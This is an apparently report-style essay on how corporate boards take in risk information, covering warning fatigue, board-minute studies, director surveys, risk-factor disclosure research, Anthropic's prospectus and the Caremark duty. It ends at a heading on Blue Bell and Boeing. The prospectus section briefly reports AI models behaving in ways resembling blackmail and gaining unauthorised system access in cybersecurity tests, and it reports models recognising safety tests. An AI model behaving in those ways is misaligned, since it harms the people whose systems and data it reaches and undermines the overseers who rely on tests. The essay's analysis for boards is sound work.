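People still heed some warnings that they see repeatedly. Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Google Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about insecure connections, but only about a quarter of those about malware and phishing.

### Talks about AI catastrophe

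Few researchers have tested alarming messages about AI itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

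Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of them gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one range.

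Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. People also became more confident in their answers, and newcomers' confidence changed most.

This is weak evidence. There was no control group, and people who choose to attend a talk with that title are unusual. Their starting median was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. They answered again straight after the talk, when they may have felt some pressure to agree, and the speaker was one of the study's researchers. Nobody checked whether the change lasted a week.

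An hour with a persuasive speaker would still plausibly affect directors who are new to the subject more than those who know it well. A rise in their estimates could be a sensible response to good arguments. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because hearing one speaker for an hour gives them little reason to feel sure of a probability on which specialists disagree so widely. A board could hear a well-informed critic at the same meeting and wait until the next one to vote.

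*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested some critics' claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, people who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more in any case.

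That should reassure directors who think that discussing extinction will make them care less about ordinary harms. But survey respondents can worry about as many things as they like, whereas a board may have only 30 minutes for all AI risks. If extinction takes 25 of those minutes, the other risks get five, even if every director cares about them as much as before.

### Hearing the same people again and again

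Cry wolf effects may well be stronger in boardrooms than among people who receive tornado warnings, but no one seems to have measured this. Most people never meet anyone from the agency that issues tornado warnings, whereas a board hears most of its warnings from a few managers (employees sometimes raise alarms too, as they have at OpenAI). Directors can therefore form a view of each person, which helps if they know who tends to exaggerate. But one embarrassing false alarm could make them discount everything the head of safety says, including about unrelated risks.

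Directors also have trouble telling which alarms were false. After a tornado warning, residents know within hours whether a tornado came. If a board delays a model while engineers change it, and no disaster follows, the warning may have prevented one or may have been a mistake. Directors can easily remember it as a mistake. They can reduce this problem by asking what the engineers found during the delay, because a confirmed flaw shows that the alarm was right even though nothing happened.

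If the model had no flaw, the safety team should say so and explain why the test flagged it. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) recommends that agencies issuing disaster warnings be this open, because openness can limit scepticism and protect trust in the message and its source.

The fear of crying wolf can itself do harm. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, points out that officials may play down a flood or bushfire, or delay the warning, because they worry that the public will tire of hearing from them. Safety staff who have had two false alarms might likewise wait for stronger evidence before raising a third. They would then be raising the decision threshold without telling the board, and could miss real dangers, just as the road-salting computer missed 11 of 18 freezes when its threshold was a 40% chance of ice. Directors can prevent this by setting the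 threshold themselves and telling staff in advance how many false alarms they expect it to produce.

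## Studies of boards: what directors receive and what they do with it

Directors can't set thresholds for their staff or question a forecast unless they have the right papers and enough time to discuss them. *Insights from the Boardroom* (Slagmulder, 2022) notes little evidence on how boards oversee risk as a group. But a few researchers have obtained unpublished data on board reports, or minutes and transcripts of meetings, and others have interviewed or surveyed directors.

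### Which boards get fuller reports

*The Importance of Directors' Information Access*, an INSEAD working paper, uses unpublished data on what companies tell their boards about risk. Boards got fuller and more frequent reports when more of their directors were independent of management and when the chair was not an executive. A non-executive chair gives outside directors more influence over the agenda and the reports.

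This seems to contradict the friendly-board model, in which chief executives tell strict boards less, but both could be right. Independent directors probably demand more quarterly reports, but they can't force a chief executive to share a private doubt. An AI company with an independent board might therefore give its directors more test results but fewer candid remarks about what the results mean.

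Companies whose boards received fuller reports went on to have lower risk and better performance. The relationship was stronger at companies that financial analysts also followed closely, perhaps because the analysts' work helped directors understand the internal reports.

This doesn't prove that the reports made the companies safer. A careful chief executive might write thorough reports and also avoid dangerous projects, which would make the company safer even if no director read the reports. Outside pressure could also lead a company to improve its reports and reduce its risks at the same time. *The Influence of Board of Directors' Risk Oversight on Risk Management Maturity* (Ittner and Keusch, 2015) describes how inquiries into the 2008 financial crisis and new listing rules raised expectations of boards.

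Managers of a stable business may also report more fully because they have little bad news to hide. Measuring risk after the reports doesn't rule this out, since a company that is stable one year is usually stable the next. Better evidence would come from a rule that made some companies report more while similar companies kept reporting as before.

Even then, the result might not apply to catastrophes. Research on company risk usually measures how much the share price or profits fluctuate, and both can stay steady for years while a small chance of disaster grows.

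### Registers and heat maps

Many boards read about risk in a register, a list of the organisation's main risks that usually gives the likelihood, impact and safeguards for each. For *Reconciling risk as threat and opportunity*, Bryce, Ashby and Ring (2024) interviewed 30 people in Britain, mostly directors, who between them held board-level posts in 62 organisations. The researchers asked each person to concentrate on one organisation, so the interviews mainly cover 29 of the 62.

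Some interviewees described risk mainly as a threat. Their boards chose a strategy first, then considered what could go wrong and expected outside directors to check the safeguards. Others were more worried about missing opportunities. The chief executive of a housing organisation said that taking no risk might be the biggest risk. Bryce and colleagues associate formal, well-documented procedures with a focus on threats and looser ones with a focus on opportunities, though the same board could shift between the two from one decision to the next.

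A risk register usually has columns for harm but none for gain, which encourages directors to think about threats. One bank's chief executive wanted registers to include things that could go right as well. Directors deciding whether to release an AI model need to compare the downsides of a delay with the harm it might prevent. If the harm is in the register and the downsides of delay are in a separate strategy paper, they have to put the two together themselves.

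Several interviewees regarded the risk register as a formality. One described it as "bloody hoops we've got to jump through", and another spoke of blowing the dust off it every quarter. Boards often rushed through the register when it came near the end of the agenda. Some directors liked coloured heat maps (risk matrices) but warned that a display that seldom changes encourages box-ticking.

Some directors checked what managers told them by visiting the business and talking to junior staff, which they called "kicking the tyres". One outside director wanted to know whether the messages lower down in the company matched those that reached the board. At an AI company, directors could make the same check by talking to the engineers who run the safety tests.

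The interviews are weaker evidence about how registers affect decisions. The researchers looked for participants partly through professional contacts, and 21 of the 50 organisations they approached declined. Participants described their own conduct, and nobody compared boards' decisions with and without a register. Boards that already see risk as a threat may simply rely on registers more.

### What happens in meetings

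In *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) studied a year of minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes covered 402 board and committee meetings and recorded what each person said, so the study didn't depend on directors' memories. The table gives averages across the companies, with details from the working-paper version.

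| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Management offered the board more than one option | 1% of decisions |
| The board asked for more information or a later update | 8% of issues |
| The board took an initiative of its own | 8.1% of issues |
| The board rejected all or part of the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% of decisions |
| Directors did not vote unanimously | 3.3% of decisions |

In 63% of meetings, the boards asked for information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once. They differed widely, with one asking for more information on 1% of issues and another on 21%.

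Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach give an example of how much these differences can matter. Two large companies asked their boards to approve expensive early-retirement plans, and directors at both asked what the plan would cost. One chief executive gave a single total without explaining what it included, and the board approved the plan almost immediately. The other gave a detailed breakdown, but the board still wanted to know which employees would qualify and what kinds of people would replace them. It approved the plan only at its next meeting, after discussing the answers. A board that hears "a 1.5% chance of a major attack" could likewise accept the figure or ask what it leaves out.

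Boards also had trouble when they did challenge management. Two boards wanted large cuts to the annual budget. One got them, but at the other company the chief executive said the board's intervention was close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the original budget. At another company, the operational figures got so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them, and the board took many months to decide that the company needed a new chief executive.

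The directors nearly always saw a single proposal, so they had to think of any alternatives themselves. A board that sees only a plan to release a model may not consider releasing it to fewer customers or testing it for another month. But more options don't guarantee a better discussion. When one board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions, it put off the choice for months and told the parties to agree among themselves. Directors who asked for alternatives usually also wanted to know which one management preferred, so a board paper should probably include the options and a recommendation.

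The low rejection rate may understate the boards' influence. Managers can drop proposals they expect to fail, and the minutes record many disagreements that directors settled before voting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also had no record of conversations outside the meetings.

These companies differ from AI developers in important ways. The government wholly owned nine of the eleven, and directors earned only $185 to $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors to be more active, but note that in interviews, directors of large listed companies, mostly American, described a similar reluctance to confront the chief executive.

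### Chief executives who set the tone

A chief executive can also influence a board by sounding confident. *Setting the Tone to Get Their Way* (Tuggle, Borgholthaus and colleagues, 2024) analyses transcripts of board discussions at 88 public companies, covering 197 chief executives over 20 years. The researchers used software to measure how positive the language was when boards discussed taking risks. According to a summary by the Strategic Management Society, an academic association, discussions were more positive under narcissistic chief executives, and the positive tone led companies to put more resources into risky strategies.

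The researchers couldn't give personality tests to 197 chief executives, so they estimated narcissism from each one's pay relative to other executives, how prominently company reports displayed their photograph, and how often the reports mentioned their name. These measures are rough, since a famous founder might score highly on all of them without being a narcissist. Directors might also defer to that founder because of past success.

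The study is still the closest thing to direct evidence of framing in boardrooms, because it uses what people said in real meetings. But the chief executives were proposing different projects, so the study can't separate the effect of their wording from the effect of the facts. Some discussions may have been positive because the projects were good.

Chief executives who chair the board can also set the tone by calling on enthusiastic directors first and inviting outside experts who like the plan. Companies can counter this by having someone else chair the meeting and letting the head of risk speak. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, risk officers don't usually attend board meetings, and chief executives are arguably selective in what they share.

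Including risk officers in board discussions can change a decision. *Remaking risk oversight* (2026), from the Center for Board Matters at the accounting and consulting firm EY, describes a company whose board formally involved the chief risk officer in strategy discussions. One of these discussions led the company to delay a product launch until its safeguards were ready. This is a single story from an executive who favoured the practice, but the decision is similar to the one an AI company's board faces.

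### How much a board can take in

Even a candid chief executive has to compete for directors' attention. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) combines company filings, surveys and interviews with directors. A typical large US company has ten directors, who meet about eight times a year. They are supposed to read hundreds of pages before a meeting, on subjects from AI to geopolitics. Regulators and courts keep giving boards more to oversee, but boards have not become much larger or started meeting much more often.

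If the papers for each board meeting run to 300 pages and a director spends two minutes on each page, the reading takes ten hours per meeting, or 80 hours a year for eight meetings. At that speed, a director who reads the invented 140-page board paper from the beginning reaches the 1.5% on page 112 after about three and three-quarter hours.

Directors have even less time together. A risk chief at an insurer described two-hour board meetings to Bryce and colleagues, with separate meetings for committees. Eight such board meetings a year would total 16 hours. *Boards Are Spending More Time On Risk*, from Corporate Board Member, a publisher for directors, cites research that found boards spend 36% of meeting time on operational and financial performance and 25% on strategy. Those proportions would leave about six hours a year for everything else, including executive pay, legal matters and most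 discussion of risk. Committee meetings add time, but only some of the directors hear those discussions.

Shapira and colleagues argue that boards lack shared attention more than anything else. Overloaded directors rely on mental shortcuts and lose the motivation to learn about unfamiliar subjects, which for many of them would include AI safety. Boards are also reluctant to drop topics that the law requires or that are in the news, so long-term and systemic risks tend to get less attention. The researchers want regulators to tell companies how to behave but let the companies decide which matters go to the board. That would free up directors' time, but a company could then keep an awkward AI risk away from them.

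Boivie, Bednar and colleagues (2016), in *Are boards designed to fail?*, are more pessimistic. They reviewed nearly 300 articles and identified ten barriers to effective monitoring. Some concern individual directors, who often have demanding jobs in other industries. Others concern the board, which may meet infrequently or defer to a powerful chief executive, or the company, which may be large and complex. They conclude that even able and motivated directors are unlikely to monitor most large companies effectively, and that some companies may be "too big to monitor".

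In FM magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* (2016), three of the researchers doubt that a board like General Electric's could understand every one of the company's businesses well enough to judge what managers were doing. In 2015 the conglomerate had revenues of $117 billion and more than 300,000 employees, and its part-time directors attended 13 board meetings.

One reply is that imperfect monitoring is still useful. Conversable Economist's *Corporate boards stop expecting the impossible* (2016) accepts much of the argument but points out that boards can reduce each barrier, and that some improvement in monitoring is probably better than none. It also recommends relying more on outside monitors such as auditors, lenders, regulators, unions and the press. For AI companies, this supports outside testing of models. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) describe a large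 body of research that proposes ways to make boards better monitors.

Some evidence also suggests that effort helps. Bryce and colleagues describe a study by McNulty and others in which boards that worked harder at reading papers and discussing issues had lower exposure to financial risk, especially if their members also challenged one another. The Israeli minutes suggest that boards can choose to be more active, since some asked for information far more often than others. The most pessimistic conclusion therefore seems too strong, although neither result shows that a board can monitor everything.

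Boivie and his colleagues think boards work best as advisers and in short bursts, for example when they replace a chief executive or consider an acquisition. An AI company's decision to release a major model is similar, because it happens at a definite time and directors can set aside time for it. They are much less likely to notice gradual changes, such as staff giving an unreleased model increasing access to the company's own systems. A board could turn some of these changes into occasional decisions by requiring its approval before a model gets a particular kind of access.

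Shorter papers would help directors only if they kept the important facts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* describes boards that leave AI to the chief technology officer and get "a sanitized two-page update once a quarter". *Keeping boards in the loop* (2019), based on reviews of five organisations with poor board information, attributes boards' difficulties partly to group dynamics and cognitive biases, which shorter papers wouldn't remove.

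### What directors say in surveys

Directors seem fairly content with the reports they receive. In 2026, Corporate Board Member surveyed directors of US public companies, using a questionnaire it developed with EY. The EY Center for Board Matters gives the final number of respondents as 157. Between 72% and 84% of directors rated each of four kinds of risk reporting as robust or as having only minor gaps. Only 15% chose the quality of management's reports as one of the areas most in need of improvement.

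In the same survey, only 32% said that reporting on emerging risks had improved in the past two years. This is compatible with the previous result, because the question asked how the board's approach had changed and directors could tick as many answers as they liked. Directors whose reports were already good or still poor had no reason to tick that one. Corporate Board Member's *Boards Have More Risk On The Agenda* also reports that only 25% gave their company's risk function the top rating for identifying emerging risks, compared with 46% for controls and compliance, which is a clearer sign of weakness.

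Other answers suggest that some directors were too confident. About 80% were mostly or fully confident that their board's oversight suited today's risks. But 42% said the failure of a critical supplier would disrupt their company significantly or severely, and only 27% regularly got reports on how much the company depended on its main suppliers.

In interviews for the EY report, directors and risk executives repeatedly said that managers were reluctant to raise problems before they had an answer. "Executives don't want to say anything until they have a solution," said one risk executive. That habit would be especially harmful at an AI company, because some safety problems have no known solution and the board might not hear about them for years. One director's board had tried to change the habit by asking managers to bring their "unfinished work" and promising to support them.

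Directors were less satisfied in another survey, which Diligent's research institute ran with Corporate Board Member. Diligent's *Sharper assurance, better judgement* (2026) reports that boards had plenty of risk information, but many doubted that it gave them the assurance they needed. Diligent sells software to boards and EY sells advice to companies, so both benefit if directors feel they should do better.

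Surveys about AI find larger gaps, according to figures collected by CLS Blue Sky Blog. In a 2025 EY survey, two-thirds of directors said their boards didn't know enough about AI. A 2026 survey by the consultancy Protiviti and the directors' network BoardProspects found that 26% discussed AI at every meeting. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in 2026 that 23% of directors described themselves as fluent in AI, which could mean anything from using a chatbot comfortably to understanding a safety evaluation.

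*Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025) reports a National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) survey of 211 respondents on what boards had done about AI. More than 62% said their boards had set aside time to discuss AI, but only 23% had assessed how it might disrupt the company, and 21% had audited where the company used it. Sandlin and colleagues warn against "circular governance", in which the people under oversight set the terms of that oversight. A board that discusses AI but never checks how the company uses it would be vulnerable to this.

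These surveys cover public companies in general, and directors of AI developers probably know more about the technology. The samples are also fairly small. A result of 72% from the 157 directors would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points even if they were a random sample, and directors who answer such surveys may be more interested in governance than most.

Directors can say fairly reliably whether their board has discussed AI or ordered an audit, but they are much less able to judge whether a report is complete, because they don't see what managers left out. People in disclosure experiments were often not suspicious enough when information was missing, and directors who are satisfied with their reports may be making the same mistake.

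The published results don't cover what directors understood from their latest risk report. A researcher could ask directors right after a meeting how likely and how harmful they thought the main risks were, and compare their answers with what the report's writers believed. Budescu and colleagues made a similar comparison for readers of climate reports, but no one seems to have tried it with a board.

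## Studies of risk disclosure: length, stock wording and Anthropic's prospectus

Board papers are confidential, so researchers can't study them in large numbers. They have instead analysed tens of thousands of the public filings in which US companies must describe their risks. The findings apply to board papers only indirectly, because companies write the filings for investors, who mostly can't question the writers and are deciding whether to buy shares, not whether to release a product. Still, managers and lawyers are likely to contribute to both kinds of document, and some of the pressures that lengthen one probably lengthen the other.

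### What risk factors are for

Before a company first sells shares to the US public in an initial public offering (IPO), it files a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form S-1. Its risk factors section lists what could harm the company and its investors. The SEC has required a similar section in annual reports since 2005. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) explains that a description in words is enough. Companies don't have to give a probability or the size of the loss, which are two of the figures a director needs for the threshold formula.

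Risk factors also help companies defend themselves in court. Suppose a company forecasts 20% growth and misses, and its shareholders sue. Under a 1995 law, a judge can dismiss the case early if the forecast came with "meaningful" warnings about what might go wrong. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018) point out in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* that the SEC's required risk factors can serve as those warnings. The 1995 law doesn't protect forecasts made in an IPO, but an older judge-made rule offers similar protection. Lori Zyskowski, a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn, acknowledged that fear of lawsuits largely drives what companies disclose about risk, according to FEI Daily, a publication for finance executives.

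### Why companies write at length

Official guidance asks for short warnings that are specific to the company. But *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to consider warnings inadequate when they were longer and used more stock wording.

The 2018 working-paper version covers 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled on whether the company's warnings were adequate. The researchers compared these rulings with the risk factors in 231 annual reports from the same companies, allowing for differences in size, riskiness and industry. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile in length reduced the chance that a judge would find the warnings inadequate by 7.6%. The same percentile increase in vagueness, measured by the use of fewer names and figures, reduced it by 13.7%.

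The judges' written opinions suggest why. When they found warnings inadequate, their most common reason was that the company had left out an important risk. A long list leaves out fewer risks, and a vague warning covers more of what might happen. One judge ruled for Motorola partly because its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another accepted a company's wording because it was "virtually identical" to wording an appeals court had approved.

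SEC staff write to companies whose disclosures fall short. The researchers read 200 letters about risk factors. Staff asked the company to add a risk in 57 of them and to remove one in only 7. In a larger sample of 33,725 company-years, companies that used more of their industry's stock wording were less likely to get such a letter, but only by about 0.5%. The length of the disclosure made no clear difference.

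Cazier and colleagues warn that these correlations don't prove that length and vagueness caused the favourable outcomes. The long, vague sections may have been better in ways the study didn't measure. The result on vagueness also came mainly from leaving out the names of people, places and organisations, not from leaving out numbers, so it gives lawyers little support for deleting probabilities from a risk report.

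Even a tiny legal benefit can make a longer disclosure worthwhile for the company. Suppose an extra page of warnings costs $5,000 to write and losing a lawsuit costs $50 million. The page pays for itself if it reduces the chance of losing by 1 in 10,000. This calculation leaves out the reader's time, which the company doesn't pay for.

Managers who write board papers have a similar incentive, because a director may later ask why they left out a risk but will seldom ask why they included one. A board can set a page limit, but managers will then need assurance that directors won't blame them for reasonable omissions.

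### What readers learn from risk factors

The IRRC Institute (2016) reviewed the risk factors disclosed by 50 large companies and found them often generic and repetitive, with little to help investors tell important risks from minor ones.

Risk disclosures can still be informative. Hope and colleagues describe a study by Campbell and colleagues (2014), who counted risk-related words in annual reports. Companies with more debt wrote more about the risks of debt. Companies that used more risk words later had more volatile share prices, even after the researchers allowed for past volatility. So managers were describing real differences between companies. However, Cazier and colleagues cite later evidence that share prices now react less to unexpected risk disclosures.

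Hope and colleagues tested whether investors learn more from specific wording. They counted the names, places, dates, percentages and amounts of money in each risk section and divided the count by its total words. For example, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" has two specific items in nine words, a score of 0.22. A sentence that instead referred to "one of our geographic segments" and "one supplier" would score about zero.

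The more specific a company's risk factors were, the more its share price moved, up or down, in the three days around the filing. To test whether these companies' shares were simply more volatile, the researchers compared the wording of risk factors filed in 2006 with price reactions to the same companies' annual reports from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the section. They found no relationship, which makes it more likely that investors were reacting to the wording.

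Specific risk factors also seemed to help financial analysts judge how uncertain a company's future was. Morgan Stanley has its analysts give each company an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation as well as a main one. If they judge risk well, a wide gap between the two should mean that the share price often ends up far from the main valuation. This was true only for companies with more specific risk factors. This is probably the most relevant finding on risk factors for boards, because it concerns how well readers judged risk and not just whether they reacted.

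The finding on share prices may not carry over to AI companies' public filings, because the effects appeared only among companies with little to lose from informing competitors. Companies with more to lose wrote less specifically. A frontier AI company has valuable secrets, so its public warnings may be vaguest where a director most needs detail, though the company has less reason to be vague in confidential board papers.

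The measure of specificity is also crude, since it gives a high score to "We opened an office in Paris in May 2025" and zero to "Our tests can no longer detect deception".

Investors can miss new information when most of a filing repeats old wording. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared US companies' filings from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier ones. Share prices hardly reacted when a company changed its wording, but the companies that changed it most had worse returns over the following months. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative about later returns.

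Investors do notice some changes to risk factors. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found lower returns around the filing date for companies that updated theirs. Quarterly reports only have to include material changes to the risk factors, which probably makes new ones easier to spot. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* found that investors were less uncertain about how risky a company was when its individual risk factors had changed more. These results are another reason to open a board paper with what has changed since the last meeting.

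Companies also tell investors how their boards oversee risk, presumably to reassure them. Suh and Ugrin (2015), in *Negativity Bias in Investors’ Reactions to Board of Directors’ Risk Oversight Disclosure*, tested the effect of such descriptions on 62 people who regularly evaluated or invested in shares. When the company's accounts indicated high risk, a description of the board's oversight made little difference to investors' judgements. When the accounts indicated low risk, the description made investors more worried and less favourable towards the company. They may have wondered why the company needed so much oversight. The sample is small, but the finding gives managers a reason to doubt that two pages on committees and procedures will make up for a bad test result.

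### AI becomes a standard risk

The Conference Board reported in 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the disclosures were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about the risk.

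This rise is poor evidence of how much the danger has grown. More companies use AI, but a company also has a legal reason to add an AI paragraph once its competitors have one, even if its own business hasn't changed.

To make long risk sections easier to use, the SEC requires companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors to add a two-page summary, according to the American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?*. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to reduce what companies disclose about executive pay, as Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* reports, but this wouldn't shorten the risk factors.

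### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. The risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which also develops AI, used 38 of more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, an article for the news site Axios, gives word counts:

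| Company | Words of risk factors in IPO filing | Reading time at 240 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69,800 | 4 hours 51 minutes |
| Quantinuum | 50,400 | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| Meta | 15,600 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

A two-page summary of Anthropic's section would be about 2% of its length.

The length of Anthropic's risk section alone doesn't show that the company is unusually dangerous. Risk sections have grown since Meta went public, as Facebook, in 2012. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has a risk section of 50,400 words, though it poses no comparable threat to humanity. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Many of Anthropic's are ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff, depending on a few large customers,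 or committing to more computing power than it turns out to need.

Other risks in Anthropic's prospectus are far from ordinary. The company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also discloses that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

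### Extreme or understated?

In September, before the filing was public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would word the risk of ending civilisation. Readers later disagreed about how candid the filing was. Mills called it "unusually candid", with the "wildest IPO risk factors in history". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he wrote that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, mostly treats the problem of getting AI to behave as intended as mundane, and tries to sound like a normal business.

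ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the prospectus's main sentence about existential risk, which supports the second reading. The sentence is 61 words long and begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Readers learn what the concerns are about only after 36 words. The sentence describes the danger as arising only if developers fail to use "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures", and it gives no probability. Elsewhere, Anthropic concedes that its own safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them. Readers have to combine the two statements to see that the condition for catastrophe may already be partly met.

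The sentence also omits how worried some of those people are. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who read only that "concerns have been raised" would not guess that the chief executive shares them or puts the odds so high.

The two readings are compatible, because Mills was comparing the filing with other companies' prospectuses and Mowshowitz was writing for people who already knew Anthropic. The warning is extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with the chief executive's own estimate. It is also much milder about extinction, which has no precedent, than about break-ins that have already happened. Lawyers can defend a description of a past incident more easily than a guess about extinction.

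Neither comparison shows whether the section is calibrated, because Amodei's figure is a guess and only a survey of investors could show what they took from the warnings. Anthropic's interests also matter in judging the warnings. Ortutay suggests that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways the company's main selling point. So even a completely sincere warning can both protect Anthropic in court and advertise its product.

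### What a director could decide from it

Anthropic's directors presumably have much better information than its prospectus contains. But a long board paper written with lawsuits in mind might resemble the prospectus, which raises the question of what directors could decide from such a paper. The table lists five of Anthropic's warnings, two of them from a September draft of the prospectus described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

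| Anthropic's warning | Decision it affects | What a director would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Models may be aware of safety tests (draft) | Whether to rely on a passed test | How often this happens, and how it changes their behaviour |
| Models write a growing share of the company's code and help with safety research | How much access to give a model inside the company | Which systems the model can change, and who checks its work |
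| Safeguards against misuse are incomplete | Whether to release a model now | How often they fail, and what a delay would fix |
| Insurers may be unable to cover an AI catastrophe | How large a loss to plan for | An estimate of the loss, and who would bear it |
| The returns on safety spending are unclear (draft) | How much to spend on safety | How much the company spends now, and what more would achieve |

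Directors can use each warning to decide what to ask about, but none is enough to decide how to vote. The first warning, about models' awareness of testing, shows how much the missing numbers can matter. Anthropic's draft called this awareness "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In the earlier example, 5 in every 1,000 models are seriously flawed and a test catches 95% of them, so a model that passes has a 0.026% chance of being flawed. If half of the flawed models recognise the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 47.5% of the flawed models, and a model that passes has a 0.28% chance of being flawed.

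If a $200 million delay would remove the whole risk of a $200 billion loss from a flawed model, the board should delay when the chance of a flaw is above 0.1%. It should release a model that has passed the test if models never recognise the test, and delay it if half of flawed models do. The phrase "significant limitation" fits the second case, but it would also fit a case in which a tenth of flawed models recognise the test. The chance of a flaw would then be about 0.08%, below the 0.1% threshold, and the board should release the model.

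The warning about insurance is useful because, if a catastrophe would exceed what the insurance industry can pay, much of the loss would probably fall on people outside the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its directors therefore have a stronger legal reason than most to count losses to others. Counting those losses lowers the threshold for delay, but the directors would have to estimate them themselves.

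The Straits Times reports that the draft didn't say how much Anthropic was spending on safety research. Earlier in September, the company had published the share of its computing power for AI research that went to safety work in a sample week in July, which was about 6%. That figure would be more useful to a director setting a budget than a page on why safety is expensive, though the director would also want to know what the safety team could do with a larger share, such as 7%.

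Investors can sue a company's directors over false or missing statements in its prospectus, so Anthropic's directors have a personal reason to check that the list of risks is accurate and complete across all 93 pages. But even an accurate and complete list may not help them decide which risk, if any, should delay the next model.

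## Inquiries and court cases after disasters

Boards rarely publish the papers they base decisions on, but these can become public after a disaster. Shareholders who sue can demand the minutes, and investigators can question the people who wrote the reports. The best-documented cases come from the ice cream, aircraft, banking and nuclear power industries rather than from AI.

### The Caremark duty

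Delaware's courts set much of the law on US directors' duties, because so many large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated there. The Caremark duty, named after a 1996 Delaware case about a healthcare company, requires directors to set up a system for reporting risks to the board and to respond to its warnings. Directors breach this duty if they make no real attempt to set up such a system, or if they knowingly ignore the one they have.

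Directors are liable for a poor reporting system only if shareholders show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their duty, as *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019) explains. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats the courts' description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

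In judging whether directors met their duty, courts look at whether information reached the board and whether the board paid attention to it, not at whether its decision was right. If directors hear that a release carries a 1.5% risk of a major attack, discuss it properly and go ahead, they are very unlikely to be liable even if the attack happens. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that senior managers have a similar duty, which includes passing serious warnings up to the board.

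Most of these lawsuits end early, when a judge decides whether the shareholders' allegations would amount to a breach if true. The suits against the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing passed that stage but settled before any court decided whether the directors had breached their duty.

### Blue Bell and Boeing

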